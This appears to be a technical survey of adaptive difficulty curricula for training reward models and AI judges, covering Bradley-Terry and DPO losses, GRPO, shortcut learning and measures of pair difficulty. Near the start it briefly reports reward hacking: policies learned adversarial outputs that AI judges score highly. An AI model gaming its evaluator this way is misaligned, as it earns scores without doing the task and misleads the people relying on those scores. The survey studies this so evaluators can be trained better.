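# Adaptive difficulty curricula for training reward models and AI judges

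## What are evaluators, comparison pairs and curricula?

An adaptive difficulty curriculum adjusts the difficulty of a model's training examples to the model's progress. Researchers have begun to use such curricula to train reward models and AI judges, which assess the output of other AI systems. Most of these models learn from comparisons, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Some comparisons are obvious, while others would be difficult for an expert. The curriculum determines which comparisons the model trains on at each stage, usually starting with obvious ones and moving towards those that are close or deceptive.

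### What evaluators do

An evaluator is a model trained to assess responses. The most common kind, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. A judge is a language model that writes a verdict on which of two responses is better, often after some reasoning. A critic looks for errors, either in a whole response or in one step of it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes step-by-step critics as "process reward models", which mark each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. These categories overlap. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges that compare two responses, but also a "pointwise" judge that scores a single response, as a reward model does. It reasons about the response in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10.

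Developers use evaluators mainly to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model called the policy writes responses, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns higher scores. After training, a system can also produce several answers and use the evaluator to pick which one to show. Evaluators also check quality. For instance, in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge examined websites and marked each listed requirement as working, broken or unverifiable.

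Errors probably do the most harm in the first of these uses, because training pushes the policy towards outputs that score well, even when the scores are wrong. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports policies that did very well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, because they had learned to write adversarial outputs that such judges rate highly.

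### Preference pairs

Nearly all of this work uses preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label marking the better one. In the standard procedure, a language model (the generator) writes both responses and a person chooses between them. Labels can also come from another AI model or from how the pair was constructed. Whitehouse and colleagues used 22,000 pairs without human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one that failed to reach the known answer. For 17,000 prompts from real users, they had a language model distort the request, then used its answer to the distorted version as the worse response. All of these methods will mislabel some pairs, and these errors are called label noise.

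Comparison pairs for the same prompt can differ widely in difficulty. For example, the prompt might be "Prove that if n² is even, then n is even." A valid proof shows that if n is odd, n² is odd too. An odd n equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so n² equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd.

An easy pair contrasts this proof with the refusal "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." An evaluator could rank the two from the apology alone, without doing any mathematics.

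A hard pair compares it with a flawed proof: "Since n² is even, n² = 2k. So n = √(2k) = 2√(k/2), which is a multiple of 2, and n is even." The algebra is right, the length is similar and the conclusion is true. But 2√(k/2) is even only if √(k/2) is a whole number, which the proof never shows.

Difficulty here means how likely an evaluator is to rank a pair wrongly, so it depends on both the evaluator and the pair. Several methods can estimate it, and their estimates do not always agree.

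### How a reward model learns from a pair

The standard method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If a reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the probability that A is the preferred one is

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. Only the difference matters. If the model added 100 to both scores the probability would stay the same, so a reward of 3 means nothing until there is another response to the same prompt to set beside it. The score of the better response minus the score of the worse one is the margin, and the training loss for a pair is

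loss = −log σ(margin).

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the valid proof 3.0, the refusal −1.0 and the flawed proof 3.5. On the easy pair the margin is 4.0, the model's probability for the right answer is 0.98 and the loss is 0.018. On the hard pair the margin is −0.5, the probability is 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. Training pushes on a margin with strength σ(−margin), which is 0.018 for the easy pair and 0.62 for the hard one, about 35 times as much.

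The ordinary loss already concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong, even without a curriculum. A curriculum changes which mistakes the model has the chance to make, and when. But if a pair is mislabeled and the model ranks it correctly, the loss treats the correct ranking as a mistake and pushes the model just as hard in the wrong direction.

In practice, a reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Lambert notes that developers commonly train it on each pair only once, to avoid overfitting. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* still uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss. It also notes that a reward model with enough training data from its own field can be more accurate and cheaper to run than an off-the-shelf judge.

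### How a judge learns from a pair

A judge produces text, so there is no score to plug into the formula. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant approach, outcome-based reinforcement learning. The judge reads the prompt and both responses, reasons, and ends with a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not, so nobody has to write example reasoning for the judge.

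The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The judge produces several verdicts on the same pair, and the algorithm compares each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge gives eight verdicts on the two proofs and three are right, its verdict accuracy, the share of repeated verdicts that match the label, is 0.375. Each right verdict gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. On the refusal pair, all eight verdicts are right, so every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) points out that a group with identical labels contributes no gradient, even when the attempts in it differ a good deal in quality.

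Poorly chosen difficulty affects reward models and judges differently. An easy pair gives a reward model a very small correction, but it gives a judge none, even though the judge has used computation to generate eight chains of reasoning. A pair on which all eight verdicts are wrong also gives the judge no correction, whereas a badly misranked pair gives a reward model its largest one.

Whitehouse and colleagues used the method to train a 70-billion-parameter judge, which scored 69.6% on PPE, a benchmark of preference pairs. The model they started from scored 65.8%, and an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with a different algorithm scored 67.9%. The gain over the earlier judge is modest, but it cannot come from better data because both judges were trained on the same pairs.

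The 0-or-1 reward is crude, however, because a judge that guesses at random is right half the time, and the algorithm then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Judges also suffer from position bias, meaning they tend to change their verdict when the two responses swap places. As one remedy, Whitehouse and colleagues tried showing each pair in both orders and rewarding the judge only if both verdicts are right, which cuts the success rate of random guessing to a quarter. Hong and colleagues object more fundamentally that the reward treats every word of the reasoning alike, so it gives no separate credit for choosing the right criterion, which often decides a subjective comparison. Training on written reasons for the labels beat outcome-based training by 2 to 9 percentage points on their subjective categories, but was only competitive on objective ones.

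Several variants keep the basic scheme. *JudgePanel* (2026) combines several rewards, normalising each within the group before adding them up. *JURIST* (2026) trains a judge to choose between computer programs, and runs the programs on test cases to determine the correct choice.

### Direct preference optimisation

Much of the evidence on curricula for preference pairs comes from a method that trains no separate evaluator. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a policy can learn from preference pairs directly. Their method, DPO, starts from a frozen copy of the language model, the reference, and defines an implicit reward for each response:

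implicit reward = β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference).

The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. With β at 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference has an implicit reward of about 0.23. DPO uses these implicit rewards in the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's scores. The update raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

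A curriculum that helps DPO is worth trying on an evaluator, but its success with DPO is only weak evidence that it will work there, even though the mathematics of DPO is very close to that of reward modelling. DPO experiments usually measure how good the policy's own responses are, and a policy can write better without becoming better at ranking other models' responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also found that DPO's implicit reward, used as an evaluator, generalises less well than a reward model trained for the purpose.

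### Curriculum learning and self-paced learning

The idea of starting small predates current language models, and *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave it the definition that most later work cites. Each training example has a weight between 0 and 1, and the chance of drawing it is proportional to that weight times its share of the full training set. A sequence of these weightings is a curriculum if the weights never fall, the mix of examples grows more diverse (formally, its entropy rises), and every weight ends at 1, so that the last stage is ordinary training on the full set.

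In one of their experiments, a neural network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, training first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then on the general shapes. It did best when it spent half the available training time on the simple shapes. A network that saw both sets mixed from the start did significantly worse, so the benefit did not come just from the extra examples. In another experiment, a small language model learned first from text that used only the 5,000 most common words, and the vocabulary then grew to 20,000. This model ended slightly ahead of one that had the full vocabulary throughout (2.78 against 2.83 for the average log rank of the correct next word, where lower is better).

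Bengio and colleagues chose by hand what counted as easy, and they say the pace "was fixed arbitrarily". They suggested that a learner might do better by concentrating on examples that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. Most adaptive methods are attempts to do this.

Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, took a step towards it by using the learner's own loss to determine what is easy, because examples that look easy to a person may not be easy for the algorithm. At each round the model trains only on examples whose loss is below a threshold, and the threshold rises until it admits the whole training set. With the reward model above and a threshold of 0.5, the refusal pair (loss 0.018) would be included from the start, and the two proofs (loss 0.97) would be left out until the threshold rose or the model improved. In 40 experiments on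 working out which nouns in a document refer to the same thing, self-paced learning reached a significantly better value of the training objective in 11, a significantly worse one in 1, and made no significant difference in the other 28. The models were of a much older type than today's evaluators.

### Four things that go by the name of curriculum

Under this heading researchers do four different things to their training pairs, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

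Reordering keeps every pair and changes only when the model trains on it. Filtering removes some pairs. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a simple classifier had a 16.3% error rate when trained only on clean, easy points, compared with 17.1% when noisy points were included. They say this is not yet a curriculum, and the gain came from removing bad examples rather than from changing the order. Reweighting keeps all the pairs but gives some more influence, either by multiplying their loss or by sampling them more often, which are equivalent on average. Generation creates new pairs of a chosen difficulty.

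Many methods combine these. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates pairs for a reward model and orders them from easy to hard. Each easy pair has one response from a model prompted to answer well and one from a model prompted to answer badly. Each middle pair has one of these prompted responses and one ordinary response, and each hard pair has two ordinary responses from the same model. The prompting determines the labels on the easy and middle pairs, while another language model labels the hard ones. The source of the responses and the reliability of the labels therefore change along with the difficulty, and a gain could come from any of the three. Each stage also uses a separate quarter of the prompts, so the easy pairs drop out after their stage. This is not a curriculum under a strict reading of the 2009 definition, in which weights never fall, but most authors now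 use the word more loosely.

Curricula also differ in whether the plan can change during training. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2015) observe in *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* that curriculum learning in the original sense follows a plan fixed in advance by prior knowledge. Such a curriculum is static, and so is an order computed once before training, even if it is based on the evaluator's own scores. An adaptive curriculum revises the choice of pairs during training according to the evaluator's competence, meaning what it can currently rank correctly on pairs of known difficulty.

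Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) built both kinds for DPO in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. They sorted pairs into a grid by the complexity of the prompt and the closeness of the two responses, designed four fixed routes through the grid, and then added a version in which the model's learning state determines the route. Kumar and colleagues' version of self-paced learning falls between the two kinds. The model's current losses determine which examples are included, but the threshold for inclusion rises on a preset schedule, by a factor of 1.3 each round.

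## Why might a fixed set of pairs train an evaluator badly?

An adaptive curriculum takes more work than training on a fixed set because it requires repeated measurements of the evaluator and often new pairs. The argument for doing this work rests on three claims. First, an evaluator learns almost nothing from easy pairs once it ranks them correctly. Second, it can rank easy pairs by superficial cues and so never learn to assess substance. Third, the models that write the responses keep improving, so old pairs resemble new ones less and less.

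### Easy pairs stop producing updates

The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair with margin m is −log σ(m). The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is

−σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) / σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m).

Training moves against the loss's derivative, so it pushes a pair's margin m up with strength σ(−m), the pair's gradient weight, which can never exceed 1. The weight is about 0.02 at a margin of 4, where the reward model is confidently right; 0.50 at a margin of 0, where it cannot separate the responses; and 0.88 at a margin of −2, where it is confidently wrong.

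Suppose a batch has 90 easy pairs at a margin of 4 and 10 harder pairs at a margin of 0. The easy pairs have a total weight of 1.6, and the harder pairs have a total weight of 5. The easy pairs therefore use 90% of the computation but contribute only about a quarter of the weight. *APLOT* (2025) delays the fall in weight by subtracting a required margin inside the loss, but the weight still approaches zero once a pair is well past the required margin.

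So the claim is true, but the loss already shifts its weight to hard pairs without a curriculum. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "implicit hard-example mining". It describes the weight as largest when the two scores are similar, but the weight is larger still when the model has them in the wrong order. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) derives a similar weight for evaluators that reason in writing before they express a preference.

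A curriculum for a reward model therefore has to do more, and it could do so by saving the computation wasted on easy pairs or by adding hard pairs that the training set lacks, since weighting can't make up for missing pairs. The objection is weaker for judges trained with a 0-or-1 reward, because the judge has to generate a whole group of verdicts before it's known whether the pair will produce an update.

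There is also a flaw in the automatic weighting. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, point out that σ(−m) is only one of two factors in the size of an update. The other is how differently the model represents the two responses. Just before the final layer, a reward model encodes each response, together with its prompt, as a list of numbers h, and the final layer turns h into a score. For that layer, the size of the update is exactly

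σ(−m) × ‖h_better − h_worse‖,

where the second term is the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit that is also proportional to this distance, assuming that the network's behaviour changes smoothly.

Close pairs tend to have similar representations, so they produce small updates even when the model ranks them wrongly. In the first section's example, the gradient weight was about 35 times as large for the pair of a valid proof and a flawed proof as for the pair of the valid proof and a refusal. But if the valid proof is ten times as far from the refusal as from the flawed proof in the model's representation, the update to the final layer is only 3.5 times as large for the two proofs.

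Xie and colleagues checked this by grouping pairs with nearly equal margins. Within each group, the size of the update rose steadily with distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in four categories, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest updates. Many of these pairs contrast a correct solution with one containing a single error.

NormBT, the proposed remedy, divides each pair's loss by the pair's distance relative to a running average. In tests on two small reward models and two training sets of 80,000 pairs, it raised accuracy on the reasoning category by between 3 and 8 percentage points across the four combinations, and average accuracy by between 1.2 and 1.7. But accuracy on Chat-Hard, a category of deliberately difficult chat pairs, changed by less than 0.6 points in every case. The correction seems to help with pairs that are hard because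 the two responses look alike, but not with every kind of difficulty.

This partly answers the objection, because the loss does give too little weight to some hard pairs. But it doesn't yet justify a curriculum, because NormBT keeps the same pairs in the same order and changes only their weights.

### Easy pairs reward shortcuts

A weight near zero does no harm if the reward model ranks the easy pairs by the quality of the responses. But the model can often rank them correctly using a superficial cue, such as the apology in the refusal. Once that cue has produced a large margin, further training on the pair does little to correct the model's reliance on it. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it works on the training pairs but fails when it no longer matches the quality of the response. The easy pairs in *Curriculum-RLAIF* may encourage shortcuts, since one response comes from a model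 prompted to answer badly and could have a recognisable tone.

Ordinary preference data contains shortcuts too. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the longer response is preferred in 56–63% of pairs in open datasets. A reward model that always picked the longer response would therefore beat chance on all of them. The earlier work also found that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

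#### Training on the easiest pairs alone

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, ran an early experiment on what reward models learn from easy pairs. They trained ten reward models on the same public dataset, each in a different random order, and averaged the ten margins on each pair to get its preference strength. By this measure, a pair with high strength is easy for these ten models. The team then sorted the training data by strength, split it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth.

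Models trained on the two tenths of the data with the lowest strength did worse than chance on validation data, probably because many of the labels were wrong. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest strength, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest. Models trained on the next two tenths performed close to chance. The easiest tenth produced a good model, but not the best one. Its training loss fell faster than on the rest of the data, while its validation loss rose.

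Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model was learning surface patterns. One of their strong pairs makes this plausible. The user asks for a singer's home address, and the better response begins with "No" while the worse one begins with "Yes", so a model could pick the better response from the first word alone. However, the researchers did not identify which patterns the model used, and overconfidence is another possible explanation. It raises validation loss even if the model ranks as many pairs correctly as before, because each remaining mistake then has a larger negative margin.

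The remedy that worked was soft labels, also called label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m).

The derivative is now σ(m) − (1 − α), which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − α. If α is 0.1, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2, and training pulls a margin of 4 back down. Beyond the best margin, exaggerating a cue that already separates the pair no longer lowers the loss. On the easiest tenth of pairs, soft labels improved performance considerably. An adaptive margin, which requires a larger score gap where the preference is stronger, helped only slightly on its own because the gaps for those pairs were already large. Combining the two worked best.

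Soft labels are less useful on a mixed training set. When Xie and colleagues applied them to all 80,000 pairs of one dataset, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 72.3% to 70.0% for one reward model and from 75.2% to 74.4% for the other. They attribute the drop to smoothing weakening the updates from every pair, including the close ones whose updates are already too small. If they are right, smoothing should depend on how easy a pair is. That is a reason to measure difficulty, though not necessarily to change the mix of pairs during training.

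#### Style against substance

To detect shortcuts, one needs pairs in which the cue favours the incorrect response. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a benchmark of such pairs in chat, code, mathematics and safety. In most cases the same model, GPT-4o, wrote both responses, so an evaluator cannot find the correct one just by recognising the stronger writer. For chat, they had the model insert a factual error. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and picked one right and one wrong. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

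Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons. The correct response has the richer style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the incorrect response has the richer style in the three hard ones. Difficulty here depends on the styles of the two responses, not on any evaluator's performance.

In one example, a reward model scored explanations of Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a correct sentence that called the case an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66, more than the correct one.

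The reward model with the best average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 89.0% of the easy comparisons and 46.6% of the hard ones. On the hard comparisons, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Random guessing would get 50%, so style was misleading the model.

Scores have since risen a great deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.5% on the hard comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 93.5% for an experimental version with more data. Evaluators that reason in writing before they decide have also improved, but those listed in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) score below the best reward models.

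| Evaluator | Easy | Normal | Hard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | Liu, Yao and colleagues |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B (reasons first) | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B (reasons first) | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
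| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |

The Skywork-Reward-V2 results are awkward for the case against fixed sets. These models use the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and all but the experimental one train on the same fixed collection of 26 million pairs. A large and carefully checked set can evidently remove most of the dependence on length and formatting without any curriculum. (The choice of starting model matters too, since the same pairs took a Qwen3 model of equal size only to 70.1%.)

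Liu, Zeng and colleagues did, however, assemble part of that collection adaptively. Over eight rounds, they trained a reward model, tested it on pairs that people had verified, and searched a large pool for similar pairs. They fetched up to eight for each pair the model ranked wrongly. For pairs it ranked correctly, they fetched fewer as its confidence grew, with four at a probability of 0.6 for the right answer and one at 0.9. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using human-verified examples as a guide.

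The experiments do not show how much this search for weak spots contributed, because they did not compare it with a random choice of pairs. They did compare ways of labelling the pairs. Human checking raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while labelling by language models without human guidance raised it by 0.1. In another comparison, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the starting model. Much of the gain may therefore come from better labels rather than better-chosen difficulty.

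Wang, Donoway and Murfet came closer to isolating the effect of the choice of pairs, because they kept the pairs and labels fixed and changed only how much weight each pair had in training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a public dataset and estimated how slightly increasing each pair's weight would affect the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. They used these estimates to calculate weights that should make the model better on the hard part and worse on the easy part, then trained again from the start.

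After reweighting, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on its easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall score hardly changed (66.9% before and 66.4% after). The weights were set using RM-Bench itself, so the gain on its hard comparisons is partly expected. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. The reweighted model depends less on style, but it is not a better evaluator overall.

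The result shows that a reward model's shortcuts depend on how much weight each pair gets, and that the fixed set already contained pairs that counteract the style shortcut. The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced style bias in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and to some extent in a model from another family. This is less encouraging for adaptive methods, because if the same weights suit several models, a static scheme computed once may provide a good part of the benefit.

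A high score on the hard comparisons does not prove that shortcuts are gone, either. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the models Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, scored 69.4% on the hard comparisons and only 57.5% on the easy ones, so it seems to have had the opposite bias, towards plain responses. RM-Bench also varies only length and formatting, so it can miss other shortcuts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the Llama-3.1-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on 291 comparisons between a response that used stored information about the user and one that did not. People clearly preferred one response in each comparison. When the reward model's input included the stored information, it chose the personalised response 81.1% of the time, while people chose it 45.0% of the time. The model's accuracy was 52.9%, below the 55.0% it would have got by always choosing the other response. Without the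 stored information in its input, it chose the personalised response only 19.6% of the time.

The model had no training for this task, so easy pairs did not necessarily cause the failure. But such failures are a problem for any set of pairs chosen in advance, because developers can add counterexamples only to the shortcuts they know about, and the evaluator may rely on others.

### The responses to be judged get better

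A judge trained on a fixed set of pairs learns from responses that particular generators wrote, but then has to assess the output of newer ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when the generators improve but the judge's training data stays the same.

Singh and colleagues used two collections of questions with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Nine language models each answered every question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, four models were right on 17–26% of attempts and the other five on 42–50%. Singh and colleagues called the first group weak generators and the second strong generators. The strong generators were mostly newer, so switching from weak to strong ones simulates the passage of time.

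Every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, both from the same generator. A judge therefore could not succeed by recognising which model wrote which answer. The weak and strong sets also covered the same questions, so a difference in results could not come from one set having harder questions. For DeepScaleR, each training set had 70,000 pairs.

The judges started from three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, and were trained in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learned to imitate written judgments by GPT-4o that had reached the right verdict. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned to prefer a judgment with the right verdict to one with the wrong verdict. The third method combined the two. DPO was applied to the judge's own judgments, so all of these results are for evaluators. A judge got credit for a pair only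 if it chose correctly with the two responses shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

All nine judges trained on weak responses did worse on strong responses than on weak ones. On DeepScaleR, the drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. For the six judges trained on MMLU-Pro, it ranged from 0.1 to 1.8, so the problem seems smaller for questions that depend more on knowledge than on long reasoning.

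Outdated training data cannot fully explain the drop. The three starting models also did worse on strong responses before they were trained as judges, by 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7 points. Strong models' mistakes are probably harder to spot. The drop was larger after training than before it in only five of the nine DeepScaleR judges.

A better test takes two judges, one trained on weak responses and one on strong ones, and compares them on the same strong responses. The judge trained on strong responses scored higher in every case. On DeepScaleR the gains ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points. The largest was for Ministral-8B under the combined recipe, which raised its score from 53.3% to 60.9%. Supervised fine-tuning produced the smallest gains, at most 2.0 points. On MMLU-Pro the gains ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points.

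A developer who replaces old training pairs with new ones loses little performance on older responses. On weak DeepScaleR responses, the judges trained on strong responses scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above those trained on weak ones.

Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, an alternative that takes less compute, in which a judge trained on weak responses is then trained on strong ones. They tested it only on DeepScaleR with DPO, adding one pass through the strong set after three through the weak set. The table gives each judge's accuracy on weak and then strong responses to questions outside its training set.

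| Trained on | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 30.8 / 27.8 | 33.8 / 29.1 | 40.8 / 38.0 |
| Weak responses | 39.4 / 33.9 | 56.4 / 54.9 | 68.6 / 65.4 |
| Strong responses | 39.6 / 40.9 | 57.2 / 59.2 | 66.3 / 69.7 |
| Weak, then strong | 40.1 / 37.2 | 55.3 / 54.8 | 66.8 / 66.1 |

On strong responses, continual training gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three models, whereas training on strong responses from the start gained 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. The paper describes the continually trained judges as better balanced between old and new responses, and the gap between their accuracy on the two is indeed smaller than for the judges trained only on weak responses. For Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, however, part of the better balance came from losing accuracy on weak responses. The outcome also depended on the DPO constant β, which is 1.0 for the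 continually trained judges in the table. With a β of 0.1, Llama-3.1-8B gained a little more on strong responses, but the other two ended up below the judges trained only on weak responses.

Judges also nearly always did worse on new questions than on new responses to questions from their training set, by up to 10.2 points. A developer who refreshes the responses but keeps the old prompts would therefore address only part of the problem.

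All of this supports replacing the pairs as generators improve, but it does not show whether presenting them in a particular order helps. Continual training goes from weaker generators to stronger ones, but it cannot test that order because the continually trained judges made only one pass through the strong set, while the judges trained on strong responses alone made three. Singh and colleagues also did not train a judge on the weak and strong pairs mixed together, which would have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the pairs.

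## How can the difficulty of a pair be measured?

A developer can get new pairs from newer responses, but must also measure how hard each pair is to build a curriculum. Pairs can be hard for at least four reasons, and training removes only some of them.

### Why a pair can be hard

The two responses in a pair may be nearly equal in quality. An evaluator can learn to find a small fault in one of them, but if neither has a fault, the label is nearly random and the evaluator has nothing to learn from it.

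A pair can be hard because its surface features favor the incorrect response. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, for example, the incorrect response has the richer style. Training can apparently remove much of this difficulty, since scores on those comparisons have risen substantially.

A pair may be difficult because the evaluator lacks the knowledge to judge it. If one answer gives the melting point of gallium as 29.8°C and another gives 39.8°C, careful reading will not show which is correct. Training on the pair might teach the evaluator this one fact, but probably not the melting points of other metals. A larger model or a search tool would help more than a curriculum.

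Finally, people may disagree about which reply is better. Some people who ask for feedback on a poem want bluntness and others want encouragement. Suppose 60% prefer the blunt reply. A reward model minimizes its loss by giving that reply a probability of 0.6, which means a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Its average loss over many people's labels is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 of a model that gives each reply a probability of 0.5, and no further training will lower it. A curriculum that uses loss to find hard pairs would keep returning to this one.

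A good measure would tell these cases apart. None of the seven below does so reliably.

| Measure | What marks an easy pair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator confidence | People agree or feel sure | Several people's time for each pair |
| Rating gap | The ratings are far apart | A rating for every response |
| External reward model's margin | Large positive margin | One pass of that model over each response |
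| Margin of the evaluator in training | Large positive margin | Nothing extra for pairs in the current batch, a new pass for all others |
| DPO's implicit margin | Large positive margin | A pass of both policy and reference over each response |
| Verdict accuracy | Repeated verdicts are right in both orders | Several written judgments for each pair |
| Generator strength | A strong and a weak model wrote the responses | Almost nothing |

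### Confidence and ratings

Annotator confidence can be measured by people's ratings of their own certainty, or by the share of annotators who choose the more popular response. With three annotators the share can only be 2/3 or 1, so a finer measure needs more annotators, and human annotation is slow. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed 20 graduate-level researchers. Comparisons took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when one model had written all the answers. At ten minutes each, three opinions on each of 10,000 pairs would take 5,000 hours.

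People can also be confident and wrong, and low agreement can mean either that the responses are close in quality or that people's tastes differ. Confidence may be most useful for checking measures that are easier to obtain. *Curriculum-RLAIF*, for example, compares margins with confidence.

The rating gap is the rating of the better response minus the rating of the worse one. The ratings can come from people, a language model or a rule. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) used a rule to build training pairs for judges of tool use, where a response consists of calls to software functions. The rule compares each call with a reference call of the same name and divides the number of identical arguments by the number of distinct argument names in the two calls. A response with one call that gets three of four arguments right scores 0.75, so the rating gap between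 it and a perfect response is 0.25. A response with the wrong number of calls scores 0.

The gap between two responses' scores measures how much worse one response is, not how easily an evaluator can notice the fault. In the example from the first section, a grader that marks proofs as valid or invalid would give the valid proof 1 and both the flawed proof and the refusal 0. The valid proof would then have the largest possible gap with each of them, although telling it from the refusal needs no mathematics and telling it from the flawed proof is hard.

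### Three kinds of margin

An external reward model's margin is probably the easiest measure to add to an existing dataset, but it shows how easy a pair is for that particular model. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) took the response pairs with the widest margin under one reward model and scored them with another that ranked similarly on RewardBench. The second model's scores left the preference ambiguous for some of these pairs. Margins also have no common scale, so a margin of 2 may be wide for one model and narrow for another.

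Many datasets get their labels from a reward model. If the same model then measures difficulty, its margin is positive on every pair because the model chose the labels, so the margin can't reveal which pairs it ranks wrongly.

The margin of the evaluator being trained is more relevant to a curriculum, because it shows which pairs that evaluator currently gets wrong. This margin is mostly noise early in training. Later it can overstate the evaluator's competence, since a wide margin may come from a shortcut or from having already trained on that pair, so held-out pairs give a better measure of it. Scores also tend to spread out as training continues, so a fixed margin threshold gradually admits different pairs. Ranking the pairs by margin avoids this problem.

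DPO's implicit margin is the implicit reward of the better response minus that of the worse one. If training starts from the reference model, every implicit margin is zero at first, so Deng and colleagues trained a small model on a small random sample of pairs before measuring the margins. The margins of a 1-billion-parameter model correlated strongly with those of a 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests that a small model can be used in place of a larger one of the same kind. But the implicit margins correlated only weakly with an external reward model's margins, and some pairs with a clearly positive implicit margin had a strongly negative external one. Someone training a reward model should probably not use DPO's margin as a substitute for the reward model's own.

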